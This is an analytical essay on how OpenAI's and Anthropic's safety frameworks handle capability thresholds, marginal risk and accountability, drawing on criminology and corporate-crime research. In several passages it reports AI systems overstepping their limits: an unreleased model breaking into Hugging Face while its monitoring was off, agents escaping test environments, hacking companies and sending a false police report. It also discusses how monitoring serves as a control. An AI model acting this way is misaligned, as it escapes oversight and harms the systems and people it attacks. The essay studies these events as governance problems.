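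OpenAI could argue that the halt did not apply, because failing to rule out an ability does not amount to finding it. A stricter reader could reply that a company will almost never be certain about a threshold of this kind, so a halt that requires certainty will almost never happen. The framework's wording did not settle whether the halt applied, and OpenAI decided within a day.

Eleven days later OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the company had concluded that the document, most of which dated from December 2023, no longer suited the systems it was building. One reason was Astra, and the other was that a different unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. Jakub Pachocki said OpenAI had not been running its monitoring on that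 model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

The Hugging Face breach shows the weakness of tying precautions to a classification. Staff underestimated the model's capability and so watched it less closely, which removed the precaution that would have revealed their mistake. OpenAI then widened its monitoring and made it compulsory for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier and less powerful model than Astra. The system is designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity and adds roughly 20 percent to the computing required. OpenAI also paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning intended to prepare models for release, and put its largest training run on hold.

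These are substantial burdens, and they count against the suspicion that companies adopt thresholds only for show. OpenAI then continued towards release. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish news item, lists the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra among the site's most-read stories of mid-November, about three months after the warning. The April 2025 framework was still the company's published rule. The threshold had led OpenAI to pause and investigate, but OpenAI decided what to do next, and chose most of its safeguards after it knew which model they would apply to.

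### Anthropic's research threshold in November

Techkoll relays a Financial Times report, published on the eve of Anthropic's stock market debut, that the company had activated the threshold for automated research in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic had disclosed the decision a week earlier in a document for investors.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of that document. The first, filed on 26 October, warned that Anthropic might not notice a significant acceleration in its research until after it had happened. On 2 November the company admitted that this had already occurred and said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

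Outsiders had reached similar conclusions slightly sooner. METR's review of the August Risk Report, published on 5 November, found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July. According to Zinner, METR calculated that figures in the private version of the report implied progress at 1.97 times the baseline, just below the threshold of 2. In the policy's own example, where normal progress is a ninefold gain each year, these rates would produce annual gains of 76-fold and 81-fold. No existing test could reliably tell these apart, and most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed in July. The day after the review was published, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's published findings, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, that the threshold had been crossed in July. She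 works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the unredacted report.

Anthropic based its decision on future models and its overall rate of progress, not on any released model. The day before, it had written in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think that model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The policy also allows Anthropic to find the threshold met if it *expects* progress to double in speed, and it did so here. Acting on expectations makes sense in this case because by the time better test scores confirm an acceleration, the research behind them is already finished. But an expectation is harder for outsiders to check than a measurement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other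 developers move faster.

Meeting the threshold does not require Anthropic to pause. At this level, Anthropic itself plans to fund ambitious research on security, test its models systematically for misalignment, and keep central records of all critical development work so that AI can search them for threats from staff or other AI systems. It also promises to outdo the outsiders in its reward programme at finding ways around its safeguards, as it already had for its biological weapons filters. At least one independent outsider must review its reports on this work.

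It is less clear which obligations took effect in November. Several of the strictest apply to a "highly capable" model, which the policy defines as one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. Anthropic had concluded that the threshold was met, but not that any particular model had crossed it. The appendix on competitors covers models that Anthropic "will imminently develop", so a promise to delay might already have applied if the company had clear evidence of a significant lead. Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating the implications. Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026), a daily news digest, reported that the company had also said it might rewrite the policy.

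On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). A month earlier, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had read the first filing as showing that the company would not slow down on its own. His reading was reasonable, and either the filing understated what Anthropic was willing to do or the company changed its mind.

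Nothing in the policy obviously required the pause. Amodei (2026) announced it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he describes Anthropic's recent actions as voluntary first steps towards laws he would like to see, including speed limits on AI that improves itself. He still considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable. The timing suggests that the research threshold played a part, but that threshold concerns Anthropic's use of new models in its own research, which a pause on general release does not by itself limit.

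### Too rigid or too loose?

In Kentucky, Virginia and the two companies, people exercised discretion over a rule. One of two plausible readings is that discretion lets commercial pressure in. Anthropic removed its pause commitment when its leaders thought they might soon have to honour it. In July 2026 it also narrowed the research threshold, a few months before concluding that it had met that threshold. OpenAI softened a halt into a partial pause while preparing a valuable product for sale. Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, makes a harsher accusation in the Techkoll article. He says Anthropic's leaders warn the public about systems nobody can control while telling potential investors that AI that builds itself is their competitive advantage.

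The November decision fits this reading less well. If Anthropic wanted to avoid its thresholds, it had a ready excuse to wait, because its own researchers and METR's were divided. Yet admitting that its AI was dramatically speeding up research might also have appealed to investors. Ghosts in the Machine cites a warning from TechCrunch that such a filing is both disclosure and marketing. Companies also have strong legal reasons not to mislead people who are about to buy their shares, and those reasons may have done more than the safety policy to produce the admission.

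On the other reading, discretion lets people fix badly drawn rules. Anthropic's 2023 policy required stronger safeguards if a model could copy itself and survive without human help. A year later the company decided that this ability, at the level it had described, did not justify those safeguards and should only prompt further tests. The old policy had also required a full assessment every three months. Anthropic found that this led its teams to put the frequency of testing ahead of its quality, so it extended the interval to six months. Both changes look sensible, but they also reduced the company's obligations, and an outsider would have trouble telling whether such changes were corrections or concessions to commercial pressure.

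How often people override a rule doesn't show whether their overrides reduce mistakes. Suppose a risk tool is wrong about 300 of 1,000 defendants and judges override it in 200 cases. If 120 of those overrides correct the tool's mistakes and 80 introduce new ones, total mistakes fall to 260. If only 60 correct mistakes and 140 introduce new ones, the total rises to 380. A court can partly find out whether its overrides helped, because it can follow the people it released. An AI company that overrides its own threshold and sees no catastrophe learns very little, because it would probably have seen none even if the override was a mistake.

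This is why loose commitment seems a greater danger than rigid calculation for AI developers at present. The companies have no calculation that determines what they should do. Their thresholds are a sentence or two long, their staff judge whether a model has crossed them, and their executives choose much of the response. Kentucky's judges had a score and a law requiring them to use it, yet within five years they were increasingly departing from it. AI companies start with vaguer rules and have much stronger reasons to depart from them.

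Companies sometimes use their freedom to do more, not only less. OpenAI accepted a 20 percent increase in computing, and Anthropic stopped releasing new models to the general public although no clear rule compelled it. But Anthropic's executives can end the pause as freely as they began it, so anyone who relies on it depends on their choices. Rigid rules also carry a risk. If OpenAI had been required to follow its framework to the letter, it might have had to stop the defensive work that Astra could do along with everything else, or its staff might have been slower to admit that they could not rule out the Critical level.

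A framework could let companies add precautions whenever they like but require agreement from someone outside the company to drop one, raise a threshold, or proceed past a threshold without the promised safeguards. Requiring companies to give reasons is not enough, since Kentucky's judges could depart from the presumption of release by giving a reason, and many did. Anthropic's current policy requires a little more than reasons. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose any change, the board approves it in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company publishes a list of the differences, but the policy does not let the Trust veto a change.

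## Whether managing risk displaces responsibility for harm

An outside veto would make a company's safety rules harder to weaken, but it would not settle who is accountable if the company follows every rule and its model still helps someone kill thousands of people. Some critics of actuarial justice suspect that people who manage risks for a living gradually stop asking who is accountable.

### The argument in steps

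The argument starts from a shift that Feeley and Simon described, from judging guilt to estimating probability. A judge who convicts a burglar finds that one person has wronged another, while an official who manages burglary as a risk estimates how many burglaries will happen and where.

Harm then becomes something to keep within limits. Sam Altman recently told Politico that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI and people's freedom to use it. Opsahl (2026) reports in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* that Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, quoted the remark and replied, "we refuse to accept that", when she announced a lawsuit against OpenAI.

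Finally, risk management draws attention away from the person who chose to run the risk. If society has agreed to tolerate a certain number of deaths, an executive whose product causes one of them can say that the total is still within the limit.

Robert Castel, a French sociologist, described a similar disappearance in the early 1980s. One of his examples was a French programme in which administrators screened infants by combining recorded facts about the mother and child. Enough risk factors could prompt a visit from a social worker, even if nobody had seen anything wrong with the baby. Castel concluded that this approach replaces the individual with a combination of factors. He also thought that specialists lost standing because they now supplied assessments to administrators, who made the decisions.

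An AI company wrongs nobody when it reduces a model to test scores. Castel's point about specialists describes these companies more closely, since evaluators write reports and executives decide. But this gives the executives more control, which is a reason to hold them more responsible.

The argument's last step doesn't follow from the others. Britain has had fewer than 2,000 road deaths a year for over a decade, and officials can forecast the next year's total fairly well, but courts still convict drivers who kill people by driving dangerously. A country can tolerate a level of harm without excusing everyone who contributes to it, as long as some institution deals with the individual cases.

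The frameworks provide no such institution. Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's framework mentions compensating anyone or explains whom the company must answer to if a risk it accepted causes harm. When OpenAI's chief executive or a designee accepts a remaining risk, they decide to go ahead without committing anyone to accept the blame. Anthropic comes closest to a later reckoning by promising to revisit, in its Risk Reports, some past decisions to use powerful models internally and to discuss whether those decisions still look reasonable given new information.

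Some company leaders do treat the risk as chosen. Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" and argues that the danger depends heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it. He thus accepts causal responsibility, which makes the lack of accountability to the people harmed more noticeable. If the danger depends on developers' choices, people harmed by a bad choice have an obvious reason to demand an explanation from whoever made it.

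### How blame moves

Criminologists have also found that risk management can move blame from one group to another. In 1996 the sociologist David Garland described a "responsibilization strategy", in which governments that doubted their ability to control crime urged householders, businesses and communities to do more of the work. O'Malley had already described the attitude behind this as prudentialism, the view that sensible people foresee risks and protect themselves with locks, alarms and insurance. On this view, a burglary victim who left her alarm off has also failed to manage her own risk.

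Offenders get more blame too. Slingeneyer explains that in prudential thinking, the offender is someone who calculates costs and benefits. If the threat of punishment doesn't deter him, a severe sentence seems deserved as well as justified by his risk profile. Penal agencies also make offenders responsible for the success of their own supervision, so the agencies can blame them when supervision fails.

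People who manage risks still blame others, but they may arrange matters so that little of the blame falls on them. The claim that risk management makes responsibility disappear is therefore too simple.

OpenAI passes a duty to its customers when it requires research institutions to watch their own staff for misuse of its biology models, much as governments passed duties to householders. Anthropic passes some duties to governments by recommending measures for the whole industry that it doesn't promise to take alone. If one of those measures would have prevented a disaster, Anthropic could say that it had asked for the measure and that governments had failed to act. That would be a good answer if the measure worked only when every company adopted it, but not if Anthropic could have adopted it alone.

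### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that one developer's model adds to the risk that other developers' models already pose. Anthropic argues in its policy that society should care about the combined risk from all developers. If one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace of development and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. In July 2026 Anthropic wrote that this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

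Under its policy, Anthropic can defend a decision partly by arguing that its systems add relatively little to the risks that other systems "unavoidably" pose. If it makes this argument when industry-wide risk is high, it must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits of going ahead and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. It promises to admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other systems.

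If a rival releases a model with High or Critical ability but without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own safeguards for that danger. It must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to prove that they are. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the existing risk from other companies' models whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient.

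Under this reasoning, every developer can be justified even when the total risk is unacceptable. Suppose, for example, that five developers have equally capable models and an attacker needs only one with weak safeguards.

| Developers with weak safeguards | Chance of a catastrophe in a year | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | |
| 1 | 1.6% | 1.5 points |
| 2 | 1.9% | 0.3 points |
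| 3 | 2.0% | 0.1 points |
| 4 | 2.0% | 0 |
| 5 | 2.0% | 0 |

If all five developers have weak safeguards, each can correctly say that its marginal risk is zero, because attackers could still use the other four models. But together the five have raised the chance of a catastrophe from 0.1 percent to 2 percent. If the public would accept no more than 0.5 percent, the total risk is four times that limit, even though the five marginal risks add up to zero.

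The table also shows who gets the blame when developers reason this way. While all five are careless, none appears responsible for any of the risk. Nearly all the improvement comes when the last weak developer strengthens its safeguards, so that developer alone appears responsible for 1.5 points of risk.

OpenAI's conditions prevent part of this problem. OpenAI must stay more protective than the rival, so it can't start a contest in which companies keep undercutting one another. But suppose four developers block 99 percent of dangerous requests, a fifth releases a model that blocks only 60 percent, and all four have a clause like OpenAI's. They could all drop to 61 percent. If the fifth developer later withdrew its model, any one of the four could point out that returning to 99 percent would achieve little while the other three stayed at 61. OpenAI's clause doesn't require it to restore the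 original level. It does require OpenAI to announce the change, which helps because outsiders would at least know when to start pressing for a return to that level.

The example depends on attackers being able to switch freely between models. If one developer's model is far more capable than the others, its weak safeguards add a great deal of risk, and an argument about marginal risk shouldn't excuse them. Anthropic accepts this for the most extreme case, since its promise to delay applies when it has clear evidence that no competitor is close.

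### The problem of many hands

In a 1980 article, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described a similar difficulty within governments, which he called the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a decision that it can be hard, even in principle, to identify who is morally responsible for the result.

Thompson preferred to judge each official by what that person contributed, knew and could have done. He rejected blaming whoever is in charge, because the leader may have had little to do with the mistake, and announcing full responsibility can become a ritual that ends the inquiry. He also rejected blaming the whole organisation, because that treats the person who objected the same as the person who ignored the objection. He did not accept the excuse that somebody else would have done the same thing, because a person can help to cause a harm that would have happened anyway.

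His approach works well inside an AI company. Suppose an evaluator reports that a test was too short, a manager leaves this out of the summary, and an executive approves the release without asking how long the test took. The evaluator acted properly, the manager hid something important, and the executive failed to ask an obvious question. An investigator with the company's records could establish this. Anthropic gives its full Risk Reports to at least 200 employees and OpenAI documents its advisory group's reasoning, so some of these records should exist.

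The approach is harder to apply to several companies. Government officials work under a common authority that can order them to cooperate, whereas AI developers compete. Developers also know much less about each other than officials in the same government usually do.

Marginal reasoning is essentially the excuse that Thompson rejected. Christopher Kutz, a law professor at Berkeley, gives a more detailed reply in *Complicity* (2000). He discusses the 1945 bombing of Dresden, where no single airman made much difference to how much of the city burned. Kutz argues that people who knowingly take part in a joint project share accountability for what it does, even if their own contribution changed nothing. This argument fits a company's staff, who work together on the same model, better than it fits rival companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which have no joint project. Rival companies are more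 like drivers whose cars together pollute a city. In such cases it is easier to say that all of them should support a common rule than to say how much of the damage each one did.

### The case for managing risk first

Developers have good grounds to reply that, in the example with five companies, strengthening one company's safeguards costs it money without reducing the risk. A moral rule that required the stronger safeguards anyway would keep the company from contributing to the harm but leave potential victims just as exposed. People who might die in a catastrophe presumably care more about whether it happens than about whether a particular company contributed to it.

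The weak point of the reply is the word "unavoidably". If Anthropic and OpenAI each treat the other's models as part of the background, each is treating as fixed something they could change together. So a company that relies on marginal risk takes on a duty to work seriously for a common rule. Anthropic recognises this duty by promising to report its efforts to encourage regulation, but people disagree about its record. Amodei writes that Anthropic has long advocated requirements to assess risk. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, says the company lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. Both accounts could be true if they concern different bills.

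The developers can also point out that their policies name the people responsible. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer oversees the policy, approves development and release decisions, interprets unclear rules and investigates reported breaches. The board receives quarterly updates on those reports, and staff can complain about the officer to a board member. A Risk Report that relies heavily on marginal risk also needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which adds approvers to a decision for which no one would otherwise be clearly responsible.

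These arrangements address the complaint that nobody can tell who decided. They are less useful to an outsider who is harmed, because the officer answers to people inside the company and its Trust. Requiring more signatures can also create another problem of many hands if each signer assumes the others have checked.

A different defence is that liability imposed after a catastrophe would come too late. In 1984, the economist Steven Shavell compared liability for harm with safety rules imposed in advance. Liability works better when companies know more about their risks than regulators do, and it is cheaper because courts act only when harm has occurred. Rules work better when the harm could exceed what a company can pay, or when victims may never manage to sue.

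Even a very valuable AI company might be unable to pay for a disaster it caused. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic's stock market debut in November valued the company at $1.5 trillion. If an AI-assisted pandemic killed a million people and a court set damages at $10 million for each death, the total would be $10 trillion. Victims who took over the whole company at its November price would recover 15 cents on the dollar, and the shares would surely be worth much less by then. Someone thinking only about the company's money would therefore treat a $10 trillion disaster as a loss of at most $1.5 trillion and spend too little on preventing it.

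Shavell's argument is a convincing reason to act before harm happens, but it does not show that the company should choose the rules, since the alternative he had in mind was state regulation. He also thought society should often use liability and regulation together. His subject was how to reduce harm at the lowest cost, so his argument leaves open whether victims are owed an explanation. Executives can still testify when their company is bankrupt and can't pay its victims.

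Aviation offers a more direct argument against blame. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system through which American pilots, air traffic controllers and others report mistakes and hazards. NASA removes the names and shares what it learns. If a pilot breaks a rule by accident and files a report within ten days, the aviation regulator will generally not fine her or suspend her licence. Pilots therefore report near misses they might otherwise hide, and airlines can fix a problem before it kills anyone. Anthropic had a similar reason for separating disclosure from penalties when it rewrote its policy.

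The protection for pilots does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, and it does not release the airline from its duty to compensate passengers' families after a crash. An engineer who accidentally left a monitoring system off is in much the same position as the pilot, and a company that punished her for reporting it would learn less about its own failures. But an executive who releases a model after reading about its dangers has made a deliberate choice. Aviation's example supports protecting people who report mistakes, which is compatible with holding the company and its leaders responsible for their decisions.

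### Blame outside the frameworks

People have continued to blame AI companies, despite what the frameworks leave out. Their accusations concern three kinds of responsibility. Moral responsibility depends on what a particular person knew and chose. Corporate responsibility belongs to the organisation, which may have set deadlines or rewards that made a bad outcome likely even though no employee did anything terrible. Legal responsibility depends on what a statute or court forbids and what someone can prove. An executive might act wrongly without breaking any law, and a company might be legally liable even if nobody in it deserved much blame.

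Jacob Coxon treated the matter as one of personal morality. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that in September, after three years of research at Anthropic and OpenAI, he announced he was leaving Anthropic because it and its competitors were not acting responsibly. Judged by marginal risk, his resignation probably achieved little, since Anthropic could hire someone else. Kutz's account explains why he might still have had good reason to leave. Amodei also believes individual choices can add up. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says that after a few do so, those companies become much more interested in that practice.

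The best-known accusation against a company as a whole is *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which appeared on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. It calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accuses it of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, and of using its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public while quietly weakening its pledges. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement, cited the removal of the pause commitments. Constantin reports that the signatories include safety researchers, critics of AI's present harms, and people who want AI built as fast as possible. Kutz signed, as did R. Jay Wallace and Jeff McMahan, philosophers who have written about responsibility and the ethics of killing.

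The statement is good evidence that talk of risk has not replaced talk of wrongdoing, since "reckless" describes a person or organisation that chose to run a risk. The organisers acknowledge that Anthropic's rivals are in the same race, but single out Anthropic because it presents itself as a safety company. That is mainly a charge of hypocrisy. The drawback of assigning responsibility this way is that a rival that promised nothing would escape the charge while posing just as much danger. If promises attract more blame than silence does, companies have a reason to promise less. The statement's immediate effect was also limited. Hiscott and Hendrycks, who work for the organisers, counted more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November, but investors had meanwhile put more than $81 billion into Anthropic's offering.

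On 14 October, attorneys general in Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. They seek financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the states accuse the company of hurting children, misleading the public about safety testing and creating AI agents that hacked other companies. They say these harms were foreseeable. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children and that its review of its misaligned models had found nothing close to the hacking incident it discovered in July. Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that California sued in November, accusing OpenAI of obstructing the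 state's investigations and endangering public and private computer systems.

Most of these allegations concern past harm or misleading statements, because the eight states are relying on consumer protection laws. It would be harder to sue over a catastrophe that hasn't occurred. Idaho comes closest to doing so when it lists "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse" among the injuries the public has suffered.

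Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) asks the court to hold Altman personally liable for "reckless and willful conduct" and alleges that he personally chose which ChatGPT features went into production. Holding Altman liable is the hierarchical answer to the problem of many hands, and Thompson's objection applies unless Florida can prove that he made those choices. OpenAI's framework gives him or his designee the final say, which might help a plaintiff after a biological or cyber catastrophe, but most of Florida's complaint concerns other harms, such as suicide and addiction among children.

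In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofit organisations sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies together. They describe hundreds of AI agents escaping from OpenAI's test environments in July, and allege that companies' agents later gained access to an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. The plaintiffs want a court order, not damages. An order that bound all the defendants would weaken each company's excuse that taking care would only make it lose ground to careless competitors, but it would not bind developers outside the case, such as those in China.

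These suits show that officials still blame developers, but it isn't yet clear whether courts will hold developers liable. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* points out that product liability law developed for physical goods, whereas an AI model's output varies with every interaction. According to Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, Anthropic itself has warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question.

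Jessica Eaglin argues in *Technologically Distorted Conceptions of Punishment* (Eaglin, 2019) that risk tools in sentencing change the meaning of the words people need for criticising punishment. "Rehabilitation" once meant helping someone rejoin society. It now often means managing behaviour through surveillance, though the word still sounds kind. "Danger" and "risk" have come to mean the same thing. In AI companies, "accepting" a risk and being the "responsible" officer have similarly become names for parts of a procedure. But the attorneys general and the signatories still use moral language confidently. Simon and Feeley described a similar divide in 2003, with experts discussing how well the penal system ran while the public talked about wickedness. The public's anger in that case fell mostly on people with little power, whereas here it is aimed at some of the world's most valuable companies.

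The frameworks could even make blame easier to prove. In American criminal law, a person is typically reckless if he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A prosecutor or plaintiff often struggles to show what a defendant knew. But Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve a written account of each remaining risk and why the benefits justify it. After a disaster, that document could show that they foresaw the danger. The same document could also help them by showing that they took the danger seriously and had reasons for going ahead, including the argument about marginal risk. A judge would then have to decide whether the risk was justified.

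The same possibility gives lawyers a reason to make future reports vaguer. Lawmakers could reduce that incentive by adapting the rule for pilots to protect employees who promptly report mistakes and to require companies to keep a full record of why they released each model.

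## What research on corporate crime says about company-written safety rules

The states suing OpenAI treat it as a business that may have broken the law. Criminologists have studied such businesses at least since 1949, when the American sociologist Edwin Sutherland published *White Collar Crime*. Their research may fit AI developers better than research on prisons does, because a large company often helps write the rules it has to follow, while a prisoner has almost no influence over a parole board. In *Enforced Self-Regulation*, the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite (1982) quotes a former president of the American drug manufacturers' association, which had commented on 60 proposed regulations in three or four years. The former president said that officials never issued at least a third of them in final form, and that every one took up a significant part of the industry's suggestions.

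Braithwaite and Geis (1982) argue in *On Theory and Action for Corporate Crime Control* that deterrence, incapacitation and rehabilitation can work against corporate crime, even though scholars had largely given up on them for ordinary crime. Managers can weigh a fine against a profit more calmly than someone in a fight can weigh a prison term. A regulator can incapacitate a company by withdrawing its licence, and a court can rehabilitate it by ordering it to reorganise. But Braithwaite concedes in *The Limits of Economism in Controlling Harmful Corporate Conduct* that the law has limited control over the complex affairs of powerful corporations.

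The legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec warns in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003) that her findings about businesses may not apply to groups with less money and political influence, such as criminal defendants. Likewise, findings about defendants may not apply to AI companies.

### Braithwaite's proposal

Braithwaite wanted to use what companies know about themselves without having to trust the companies. At one Australian subsidiary of an American drug company, headquarters usually sent three inspectors twice a year, unannounced, for more than a week each time. The government sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew when to expect the visit. The company's inspectors therefore spent at least 30 times as many working days there as the government's inspector did.

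They could also do things a government inspector could not. One quality manager suspected that his laboratory staff would assume any bad result was a testing error and record the drug as full strength, so he secretly slipped weak samples into the batch to see whether the staff would report them.

A company that can find its own violations may still prefer to ignore them. Braithwaite's answer was enforced self-regulation, which has five steps:

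1. The government makes each company write safety rules suited to its own operations. The rules must meet minimum standards that the legislature has set.
2. A regulatory agency approves the rules or sends them back as too weak, after hearing from citizens' groups and others.
3. The company pays for an internal compliance group to enforce the rules. The group must be independent of the managers it inspects.
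4. If managers refuse to correct a violation or to discipline the people responsible, the head of the group must tell the agency. Failing to do so is a crime.
5. The agency audits the group, makes some inspections of its own, and prosecutes companies that break their approved rules.

Suppose an AI developer's approved rules required it to monitor every model that works without supervision, and an engineer switched the monitoring off to save computing power. The compliance director would tell the managers. If they switched it back on and dealt with the engineer, the company could handle the matter internally. If they let the model keep running unmonitored, the director would have to report them or risk prosecution.

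Braithwaite also thought that rules written for one company could prevent more harm than a uniform rule, an argument he took from two economists. Suppose a company that breaks a safety rule pays an average of $10 million in penalties. Complying with a rule that halves the danger costs company A $4 million and company B $8 million, so both comply. Complying with a stricter rule that removes 80 percent of the danger costs them $7 million and $15 million. A still complies, but B pays the penalties instead because that is cheaper, so the average reduction falls from 50 percent to 40 percent. If a regulator instead requires an 80 percent reduction from A and 50 percent from B, both comply and the average rises to 65 percent.

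Parts of the model already existed in 1982. American coal companies wrote their own plans for supporting mine roofs, and federal officials approved them. When one company ignored its plan and a roof fall killed a miner, a court sent a mine official to jail for 60 days. Chrysler paid civil penalties for building cars that differed from the specifications it had submitted to the government. It objected that the cars still met federal emissions limits, but an appeals court held that it had to follow its own specifications.

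### Nine weaknesses

Braithwaite listed nine objections to his own proposal.

| Weakness | His answer |
|---|---|
| The agency would have to approve far more rules | Rules for one company are simpler, and junior staff could approve routine ones |
| Business would gain more influence over regulators | National minimum standards would limit cosy deals, and local people could object |
| Companies would face delay and paperwork | They should have such rules already, and would follow one rulebook instead of two |
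| Western legal systems might not enforce privately written rules | Courts already recognise some of them |
| Different rules for different companies might weaken respect for the law | More convictions would strengthen it |
| Companies would gain power over their employees | They already discipline employees, and the government could veto their rules |
| Companies would write rules that evade the spirit of the law | No satisfactory answer, though he doubted that simple rules were easier to evade than complex ones |
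| Managers can't command obedience as well as governments can | The rules would have the force of law |
| Nobody can fully guarantee the compliance group's independence | Other compliance staff should control its members' pay and promotion, and hiding violations should be a crime |

The work of reviewing company-written rules is a minor problem for an AI agency, because few companies build the most capable models. Mine officials needed a couple of working days to approve a routine plan and up to 30 for an unusual one. If an AI framework took ten times as long as an unusual mine plan, reviewing 12 companies' frameworks once a year would occupy about 16 full-time staff. Recruiting 16 people who understood the models and did not already work for the companies would be harder than paying them.

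Independence is a much more serious problem, and it worried Braithwaite's early readers most. He was reassured by drug companies where only the president could overrule the quality control director, and only in writing. He reasoned that one batch of a drug matters little to a president, who would be foolish to risk injuring customers for it. This reasoning does not apply to AI, because a new model's release may determine much of a company's revenue for the year. The chief executive may then have a stronger reason than anyone else in the company to overrule a safety objection.

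Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer differs from Braithwaite's compliance director in two ways. The officer and the chief executive approve releases together, so the person who checks the decision also helps make it. And if the company went ahead over the officer's objection, the policy would not require anyone to tell a regulator.

### Programmes for show

American law often reduces a company's penalty if it had an "effective" compliance programme when an employee broke the law. Krawiec argues that courts and regulators can't easily tell an effective programme from an imitation. A company can publish a code of conduct, appoint an officer and run training sessions without changing how anyone works.

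Suppose breaking a rule would earn a company $10 million, with a 30 percent chance of a $40 million fine. The fine costs $12 million on average, so the violation doesn't pay. Now suppose the company can halve any fine by spending $500,000 on a programme that exists only for show. The average fine drops to $6 million and the violation earns $3.5 million on average, so the discount has weakened the law. Krawiec adds that honest companies lose too, since they have to buy the same expensive programme to avoid harsh treatment if an employee breaks the law.

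The evidence Krawiec reviewed gave little support to compliance programmes. In interviews, 57 employees of four large Canadian companies could give hardly any examples of the company's ethics code changing what they did. Krawiec found only three large studies of whether law-breaking falls when companies adopt the programmes recommended in US federal sentencing guidelines, and none found that it did. One covered 485 corporations and the actions that four federal agencies took against them between 1973 and 1980. Another found that companies with more of the recommended features had *more* wilful and repeated violations of workplace safety law.

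That last result doesn't prove that the programmes cause violations, because a company that keeps getting into trouble has more reason to set one up. The studies are also more than 20 years old. Still, the studies are a good reason not to treat a named officer, a reporting line and a published policy as evidence of safety. AI developers have all three, and SaferAI rated only what the developers had put in writing. An expensive action, such as OpenAI's decision to pause its largest training run, is better evidence because a company that only wanted to look careful would be less likely to take it.

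William Laufer (1999) argues in *Corporate Liability, Risk Shifting, and the Paradox of Compliance* that companies buy compliance much as they buy insurance, spending just enough to move the blame from the company to its employees. Under the sentencing guidelines, a company's culpability depends partly on whether top managers took part in the crime, so the company is better off if the blame falls on lower-level employees. Company lawyers therefore help prosecutors build cases against "wayward" employees. Once the company is protected, it has less reason to be careful, just as a fully insured driver may worry less about where she parks.

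Laufer cites a survey of 1,694 large and medium-sized firms in which 27 percent of respondents said their organisation knowingly broke the law at least sometimes, and 45 percent of employees said they felt pressure to cut corners. These answers fit his view that the targets senior managers set often cause misconduct, but they don't establish it.

Anthropic's policy makes this kind of blame-shifting harder in one respect, because the chief executive has to approve each Risk Report and can't later claim ignorance of its contents. Blame-shifting is a greater danger after accidents that no report covered. If an AI agent escapes from a test and attacks another company, its developer will find it easier to blame an engineer for setting up the test badly than executives for leaving too little time to check it. Braithwaite concluded from his research on drug companies that they kept some records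 to establish internally who was at fault and others to hide this from outsiders. A law requiring AI developers to preserve the records that establish fault would make it easier to find out whether the engineer or the executives were to blame.

### When planning has reduced harm

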